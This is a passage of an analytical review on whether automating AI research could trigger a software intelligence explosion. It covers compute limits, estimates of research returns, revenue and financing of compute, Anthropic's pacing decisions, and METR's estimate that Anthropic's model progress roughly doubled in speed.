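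Davidson argues from history that large experiments can't be essential to improving algorithms. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. But a single company can avoid this decline by raising its budget. It could increase its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million and still put half its training compute into 500 tests, each a thousandth of the full size. Davidson thinks companies' largest runs did grow faster than their total compute, but isn't sure.

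Researchers can also predict how large models will perform by training a series of small ones, plotting how performance improves with compute, and extending the line. Chan and colleagues note that such extrapolation already works from very small scales for some purposes, and that more research might improve it. If AI learned to predict full-sized results from runs a thousandth of the size instead of a hundredth, a company could run ten times as many useful tests. But a lasting acceleration would require the method to keep improving, because the tests would otherwise have to grow along with the largest models. A participant in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hard limit in which, past some point, researchers would learn a tenth as much from an experiment a tenth of the size.

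When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can use the same computing power to run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so better software increases both research inputs. Davidson thinks this undermines the whole objection, which assumes that one input stays fixed. Chan and colleagues answer that the same improvement also makes the company's largest training runs more efficient, so researchers are no better off if they have to test their ideas near that scale.

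There is little public sign that AI has made training code improve faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000, but the true cost would be higher because gains get harder to find. METR spent more than $10,000 on AI agents and found that they were better value than people only for budgets up to somewhere between zero and $3,000. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared record histories for seven optimisation problems. AI contributed to the records for NanoGPT and for CIFAR-10, an image-recognition task, but neither record began to fall noticeably faster. These are public contests, and AI companies may be getting larger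 gains from using their own models on their own code.

Some improvements, such as better instructions and tools for a finished model, need few chips. One of the interviewed researchers said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular job, depends more on talent than on compute. Davidson argues that automated researchers would work on whichever route is least limited by chips, so a shortage of compute would stop an explosion only if it blocked every route. He still gave only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

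### An experiment that varies the chips

It isn't possible to isolate the effect of chips from company records, because other things changed at the same time. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group improves the software. With Greenblatt's weights, a team with a quarter of the usual chips should make slightly more than half the usual progress, compared with only a quarter if nothing can replace chips.

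The experiment would also have to vary labour to find the elasticity, perhaps by giving some teams far more AI agents than others. Under Greenblatt's formula, the extra agents would raise every team's output by the same percentage, however many chips it had. If labour is a poor replacement for chips, the extra agents would help teams with plenty of chips much more than teams with few.

Ho and Whitfill also want to take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in steadily larger ones. If most kept their advantage, a shortage of chips would matter less. But testing at the largest scale takes enough compute to train a leading model, which only a few companies have. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned to run their own randomised trials to measure the elasticity. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from either kind of experiment.

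AI companies could provide some of the evidence without running new experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Those figures would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's data, the fixed ratio of a third.

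## Whether ideas get harder faster than AI improves

Even a company with all the chips it needs could be held back, because each doubling of efficiency may take much more work than the last.

Forethought illustrates this with a simplified example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before.

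In terms of *r*, the returns to research effort, the slowing case has a value of about 0.6 and the accelerating case about 1.7.

### Estimating *r* from two growth rates

Nobody can count the ideas behind a real doubling of efficiency, so economists estimate *r* by comparing growth rates:

*r* = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Both rates have to be measured in doublings per year, or in logarithms. If efficiency triples in a year (about 1.6 doublings) while research input doubles, *r* is 1.6. If both triple, *r* is 1.

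The formula assumes that efficiency rises at a constant rate. If it does so while research input keeps growing, the extra input must be only offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. If progress was speeding up during the period, the true *r* is higher than the ratio.

Ho and Whitfill applied this approach to three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had already estimated *r* for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and Davidson and Houlden gave a figure based on computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

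| Field | Source | *r* | Interval | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Ratings of chess programs over time | Chess programs are a poor guide to language models |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Progress in image recognition | The range allows almost any outcome |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Training efficiency and number of papers | Paper counts miss ideas from other fields |
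| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | Training efficiency and number of papers | Very uncertain rate of progress |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Training efficiency and number of papers | Only an average rate of progress, not yearly figures |
| AI software in general | Eth and Davidson | 1–4 | None | Several fields, with adjustments | The adjustments are guesses |
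| Language models | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 1 | None | Efficiency and research input both tripling each year | Nobody knows how companies divide research spending |

Only the language-model estimate of 1.89 has an interval entirely above one, and that estimate depends heavily on how one measures research. Counting papers about language models leaves out useful work from other fields. For example, the transformer's "residual connections" owe a lot to computer vision.

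Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by OpenAI's own staff and compute. Since late 2022, its staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while efficiency grew about threefold. That puts *r* at about 0.96, half the estimate based on papers. But OpenAI also draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true value could be higher.

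The growth rate of efficiency is just as uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates for language models ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research input triples each year, these estimates imply values of *r* from about 0.4 to 2.1.

Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 allows for improvements that measures of training efficiency miss. They thought better fine-tuning and tools could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities could plausibly double it again. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the chip supply stops growing. These adjustments are larger than the difference between most of the estimates and 1, so the range doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

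### Progress that depended on bigger models

All the estimates come from a period when training compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from the added compute. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make the estimates of *r* too high.

In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. Extrapolating to the largest training runs, they estimated that the innovations made training about 6,900 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If companies had stopped adding chips in 2012, they might have seen little of this progress.

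*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers two explanations. Better methods may usually need larger training runs to be useful, in which case automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of improvements. Or researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to train larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

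Past data can't easily separate these explanations, because the chip supply never stopped growing. The difference matters because, if the first is right, even a historical *r* of 2 is weak evidence of what automated researchers could do without more chips.

### Before AI does all the research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also includes a test that applies before full automation. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

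Doubling effective compute raises a model's score on the index by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, progress becomes self-sustaining when a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research output. Each point would therefore have to raise output by roughly 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model released in February 2025. In an Anthropic survey published in 2026, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the February 2025 model hadn't helped at all, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration.

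A higher *r* would change the result. If *r* is 1.89, the requirement falls to about 8% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But the fourfold figure probably overstates the benefit, and research output rises by less than staff productivity. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and each point has probably become more valuable as AI has taken on more of the work.

### Why AI needs both more labour and more skills

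Tadepalli objects to using one number for AI progress because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research work a chip can supply on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If a model gets better at writing code at the same cost, that counts as a gain in efficiency, because it could already write code.

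Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 400. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the company can keep everyone fully occupied and get as much done as 500 researchers. Teaching AI the other 20% wouldn't increase output, because the company would still have only the labour of 500 researchers. To get more done, it needs more efficient AI, which has the same effect as a growing population of researchers.

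Efficiency alone isn't enough either, because the tasks AI can't do limit research output. On Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI can still do only 80% of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise output at most about 62-fold. That limit rises only when AI can do more of the tasks.

Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions for a software intelligence explosion, and both of these ratios have to be greater than one:

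efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research input]

Efficiency returns are the same as *r*, except that Tadepalli wants to measure the cost of running AI rather than training it. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

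### How efficiency compares with research effort

Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022 to estimate that research input grows about 2.4-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.86. He combines four estimates for efficiency. The table also shows what each would imply on its own.

| What became cheaper | Growth in efficiency per year | Weight | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
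|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on hard science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is a logarithmic rate of 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to maintain the pace of progress.

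The estimate for running costs gets half the weight because it measures the right thing, but it comes from the prices of a few openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. If all four estimates had equal weight, efficiency returns would be about 0.92 and progress would eventually slow down. The central result is therefore too close to one to say whether progress would speed up or slow down.

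Efficiency returns also depend on the choice of research input. If the input included experiment compute as well as staff, it would grow at a rate of about 1.15 a year, and returns would fall to 0.8.

### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

The share of AI research that AI can do is harder to measure, because no public list covers all the tasks. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli instead starts with METR's time horizons.

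He assumes that AI can do any task shorter than its horizon. If the horizon is four hours, then the share of research AI can do is the share of working hours that people spend on tasks of up to four hours. Long tasks count for more because they take more of a researcher's time.

To estimate how working hours are spread across tasks, Tadepalli used METR's 96 timed tasks. Tasks longer than four hours accounted for 74% of the total hours, and tasks longer than eight hours accounted for 37%. He then fitted a curve to the tasks above four hours:

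share of hours in tasks longer than *T* ∝ *T*^(−1.31)

Each doubling of the time horizon *T* multiplies the share of work that people still do by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4. If people do half of all the work now, the next three doublings reduce their share to 20%, 8% and 3%.

The 60% figure is quite uncertain because only 15 of the tasks are longer than four hours. Starting the curve at one hour lowers the estimate to 30%. Using the real programming jobs from METR's early-2025 trial, most of which were short, raises it to 73%. The longest timed task took 18.5 hours, but the best models now have a time horizon of about a working week, so the calculation depends on a part of the curve for which Tadepalli has no data.

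The next step is to remove the effect of more chips. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. With a fixed supply of chips, they would double about every 285 days. The human-only share of research would then shrink by more than two-thirds a year, a logarithmic rate of about 1.16. With a σ of 0.61, capability returns are

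1.16 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli's unrounded figure is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. With his other central values, capability returns would still be about 1.4 even if each doubling automated only 30% of the remaining work. So capability looks less likely than efficiency to be the limit, if task length is a reasonable guide to what AI can do in research.

### What the simulations found

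Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. In 49% of them, AI learned new tasks fast enough and also became efficient fast enough. In another 37%, it met only the first condition. It met only the second in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

The 49% figure is the share of simulations that produced a software intelligence explosion after he chose input ranges wide enough to cover the published evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of such an explosion, and different ranges would give a different share. The data are also noisy and come from past AI development, which may be a poor guide to research that AI does largely by itself.

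Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, so Tadepalli considers that finding more reliable than the 49% figure. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

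Passing both of Tadepalli's tests would not be enough to show that an explosion will happen, because the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training new AI systems. The model also treats exceptional research judgement as just another gain in efficiency, although the AI Futures Project thinks such judgement could drive an explosion by itself. Finally, AI never does quite all the research in the model, so the model doesn't cover full automation.

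The data also miss recent changes. METR's newer doubling time of about 3.6 months would raise capability returns to about 4.1, but that wouldn't help if efficiency were the limit. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates based on staff numbers leave out this extra labour. If efficiency has improved faster in 2026, it may be because companies are putting in much more work rather than because *r* has risen.

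### Measurements that would narrow the answer

The most useful new evidence would come from leading AI companies regularly measuring their own efficiency. Every six months, a company could use its latest methods to train models with several fixed amounts of compute, and record how much less compute they need to match the previous generation. It could also measure the cost of running its models on a fixed set of private research tasks. If efficiency improved only in the largest training runs, automated researchers would probably need more chips to keep improving it. A fixed supply of chips would limit them less if efficiency improved just as fast in small runs.

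The company would also have to record how much research went into these gains, including the work done by AI. Otherwise nobody could tell whether faster progress came from better returns or from more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that an easy way to learn how much each input matters is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

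Ho and Whitfill want experiments that separate the effects of better training data from those of better algorithms. If most of the gains came from data, the outlook would depend on whether AI could produce good data as quickly as it finds new methods. Progress could be slower in fields such as biology, where AI may have to wait for real-world results.

As a rough test, suppose a company's research input, including AI labour, grew threefold a year while its supply of chips stayed fixed. If efficiency rose fivefold a year, *r* would be about 1.5, and if it rose only twofold, *r* would be about 0.6. One year's figures could mislead, especially if the pace was changing, but several years of results consistently above one, or consistently below it, would be much better evidence than any current estimate.

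## Whether commercial success pays for faster progress

If automated researchers need more chips, an AI company can pay for them with money from its customers, or from investors who expect it to have more customers later. The company then has to build working data centres and decide how much of the new compute to give its researchers.

### What customers pay

Leading AI companies' revenue grew faster each year from 2024 until the summer of 2026. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated yearly growth for the leading companies other than Google. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) did the same for OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

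| Period | Annual rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end | Yearly growth (Todd) | Yearly growth (You and Bye) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.5 billion | 3.2-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 2026 | $105 billion (August) | 8-fold (early months only) | 7.5-fold (to August) |

The totals are approximate. When customers buy a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

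You and Bye think revenue may jump whenever AI gets good enough at a new task for people to pay for it. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT. A year later it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. The latest jump began in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, when AI agents became much more useful for coding. If they are right, the economic threshold is a series of thresholds, each bringing in more money than the last. Revenue would also keep growing for a while without better models, as more businesses adopted existing ones, so fast revenue growth doesn't prove that AI is improving fast.

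Better AI doesn't guarantee more revenue for the company that builds it, either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Its newest model had disappointed customers, and rivals were gaining ground. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second. Price cuts and discounts alone cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. Even so, 47% a quarter amounts to 4.7-fold growth a year, which matches the combined pace of 2025.

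### Whether investors waited for proof

Investors started spending long before this revenue arrived. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was only about $2.1 billion. Davidson estimates that AI could then do less than 1% of cognitive tasks, well below the 6% at which investment takes off in his model.

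Spending is still far ahead of revenue. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year, and Epoch AI expected the total across all companies to approach $1 trillion a year. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the whole generative AI market's revenue at slightly less than $200 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of the chips do work other than generative AI, such as choosing what people see on Instagram, and because data centres earn money for years. Even so, current sales alone could not justify this much building.

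So far, companies have found uses for what they built. Todd notes that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026, after historically falling by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Investors who bet on strong demand in 2023 were right, but they may still not make a profit. Some of the demand comes from AI companies that are themselves spending investors' money.

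OpenAI ordered compute aggressively in advance, while Anthropic was more cautious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in December 2025 about companies that "pull the risk dial too far". Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that underestimating demand would hurt Anthropic, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that it did. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to buy compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

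OpenAI's approach has left it much more dependent on investors. Forlini cites reports that it will spend $45 billion more this year than it takes in and that it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. It still has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it isn't about to run out of money.

Anthropic comes closer to paying for its own research. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), of which only about $2.4 billion went to serving customers (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). OpenAI had much less to spare in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it earned $6 billion between August and December and spent $4 billion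 on compute to run its models.

Anthropic also raised about $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Under the preliminary terms in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic itself would sell 97% of the shares, so nearly all the money probably went to the company rather than to earlier investors. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, $81 billion would pay for two years of compute, but it will last only about one year if spending keeps growing fourfold a year.

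The AI boom has done little for the wider economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of rising share prices brings the figure to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The economy-wide feedback in GATE, where AI makes the world richer and so leads it to buy more chips, has therefore hardly begun. AI companies are getting more chips mostly because investors are moving money into AI from elsewhere.

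### How much reaches the researchers

More compute speeds up progress only if companies use some of it for research and training. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was for serving customers. That leaves roughly $6.5 billion, mostly for research and training.

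Anthropic has a commercial reason to spend so much on research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Competition therefore pushes companies to put revenue into the research loop even when they could keep it as profit.

OpenAI's customers have taken a growing share of its compute. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024, or roughly a quarter of its compute budget if research and development cost about $5 billion. By 2025, everything other than research and development took nearly half of the budget. Commercial success still gave OpenAI's researchers more compute, but spending on research and development compute rose only about 1.8-fold between the two years, while total compute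 spending rose about 2.5-fold.

### Faster revenue but steady growth in compute

Growth in compute has not sped up along with growth in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and projects about the same for 2026. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown at a fairly steady 70% a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

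Commercial success therefore seems to have kept progress at its existing fast pace rather than speeding it up. That still matters because fourfold growth gets harder to pay for each year. A company can go from $100 million to $400 million of compute with investors' help, but going from $40 billion to $160 billion requires huge revenue or investors confident that it will come.

A rough calculation suggests that overall progress would be about 16% faster if extra revenue let companies raise training compute sixfold a year instead of fourfold, while algorithmic efficiency kept improving about threefold a year. If money ran short and training compute only doubled each year, progress would be about 28% slower. Both figures leave out the effect of funding on experiments, which would probably make the differences larger.

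For a while, OpenAI and Anthropic can keep expanding their compute faster than the chip supply grows by renting chips that others now use. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from a competitor, xAI, for as much as $15 billion a year. Together the two companies had only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

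After that they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Unless that economy-wide loop started working, compute would grow more slowly.

### Why money takes longer than research

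New revenue usually takes longer to put to use than a better training method. An AI developer can quickly rent chips that are already running, but this adds nothing to the world's supply. New chips from existing factories have to be delivered and installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by late that year it had cut this to weeks.

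The wait is much longer when the industry runs out of factories, buildings or electricity. A new chip factory takes about two years to build. A large data centre needs land, cooling equipment and a power supply, and grid connections can take years to arrange. OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $38 billion up front.

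These delays force AI companies to commit money years in advance. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already signed contracts worth $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Higher-than-expected revenue in 2026 can lead to larger orders that year, but much of the extra compute will arrive in 2028 or later.

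Gains also compound less often in a slow loop. Suppose each turn of a loop makes progress 10% faster. A research loop that takes three months turns eight times in two years, which makes progress about 2.1 times as fast. A money loop that has to wait two years for new factories turns once, for a gain of 10%. To match the research loop, that one turn would have to more than double the pace.

Investors can shorten the wait by acting on expected revenue, as they did in 2023. But if they guess wrong, the industry ends up with either too few chips for several years or more than it can pay for. Money may not be the main obstacle for now. Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading companies.

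### Customers and researchers want the same chips

A popular product makes research more expensive by increasing demand for chips. A 30% rise in chip rental prices means the same research budget buys 23% less compute. An Nvidia H100 chip rents for about $2 an hour and can run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker while chips were still scarce, Todd thinks the price might approach $50 an hour, a typical white-collar wage in the US.

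A company with fast-growing revenue could afford high prices for chip time, and those prices would encourage others to build more data centres. University researchers and companies without a popular product could not afford them, so some research would stop. Even a successful company would have to choose between giving chip time to its researchers and giving it to its customers. If investors wanted profits soon, it might favour the customers.

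Anthropic buys most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also need chips for their own AI products. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". It has started leasing dedicated data centres to reduce this risk, but replacing its current suppliers will take time.

### Building on borrowed money

The cloud companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of the cash their businesses brought in. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Reuters reported in November, in a story on the Bank of England's latest Financial Stability Report, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank warned that borrowing for AI was adding to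 risks in the global financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

Anthropic's relationship with its suppliers is an example of the circularity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and buy its models. If Anthropic's revenue fell, all three could lose sales and investment value at the same time.

Anthropic's obligations are also much firmer than its income. By November it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity even if it doesn't use it, while many customers can leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business. This mismatch would hardly matter if demand grew as Anthropic expects, but a year of flat sales could force it to cut research to pay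 for data centres.

A fall in confidence can spread quickly. On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue was flat, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's 8%, although a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive also contributed. If lenders became reluctant to finance new data centres, companies would cancel the projects they had not yet started.

After a crash, the chips already running would keep working, so progress would slow rather than stop. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so companies added two-thirds of the year-end total that year. If they kept adding the same amount each year, with no better chips and none wearing out, the stock would grow by 67% in the next year and 40% in the year after. A crash might also make chips cheaper for researchers who still had money. But the leading companies could not keep quadrupling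 their compute every year, and they would have much less reason to take risks on expensive training runs.

### When success provokes restraint

More capable AI can also lead companies or governments to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

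Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless its competitors did too. The announcement suggests that Anthropic is more willing to act alone than the prospectus implied, but the effect may be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies aren't waiting.

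Holding back a model's release might slow the progress funded by sales more than the progress that comes from using the model in research. Customers can't pay for an unreleased model, but Anthropic's own researchers can still use it after two weeks. If the pause lasted for months, competitors would probably take some of Anthropic's business and spend the revenue on their own chips.

Government rules could slow progress more because they would apply to every company at once. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 Transformer article, describes a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If progress continues at its current pace, effective compute will grow about 40-fold in that time. The bill could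 therefore have a large effect if AGI is five years away, but very little effect if AGI arrives in two years.

### Signs that the loop is strengthening or failing

Revenue alone is a poor measure of this loop because a company can spend it all on serving customers. The table gives rough thresholds for four figures that together cover most of its steps.

| Figure | Latest value | Loop strengthening | Loop failing |
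|---|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion a year (August 2026) | Above $300 billion a year by August 2027 | Below $150 billion a year by August 2027 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing fourfold a year | Growing less than 1.5-fold a year |
| Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of compute | About $1.70, down from $2.10 the quarter before | Stable while compute grows fourfold a year | Below $1 for several quarters |
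| Research and development compute spending at a leading company | Up about 1.8-fold at OpenAI in 2025 | Growing more than threefold a year | Flat while total compute spending grows |

Growth in research compute is the most important of these for the arrival of AGI, and outsiders know the least about it. If revenue tripled again but research compute grew no faster than before, customers would be getting more from AI, but their spending would not be bringing AGI much closer.

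Chip rental prices could help explain a change in the other figures. Falling prices and rising use would suggest that new data centres were catching up with demand. If prices fell while use stayed flat, the industry would probably have built too much, and cancelled orders would probably follow. Some of these figures should soon be easier to get, because Anthropic is now a listed company and has to publish quarterly accounts, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

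## Whether AI has already sped up AI progress

If AI is helping to build its successors, the leading companies' models should be improving faster than they used to. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

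### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but didn't try out the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free in the work.

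The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user's replotting of METR's chart, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. If AECI uses the same scale as Epoch AI's index, where each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, effective compute used to double about 3.4 times a year and now doubles about 6.4 times. The earlier rate is close to the industry-wide estimate of 3.6 doublings a year (twelvefold growth), so METR's starting point looks reasonable.

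The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumptions, such as how difficulty is spread across the test tasks, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the 1.9 could also be too high because Anthropic's models may be overfitted to the tests and because Anthropic was progressing rather slowly before late 2025.

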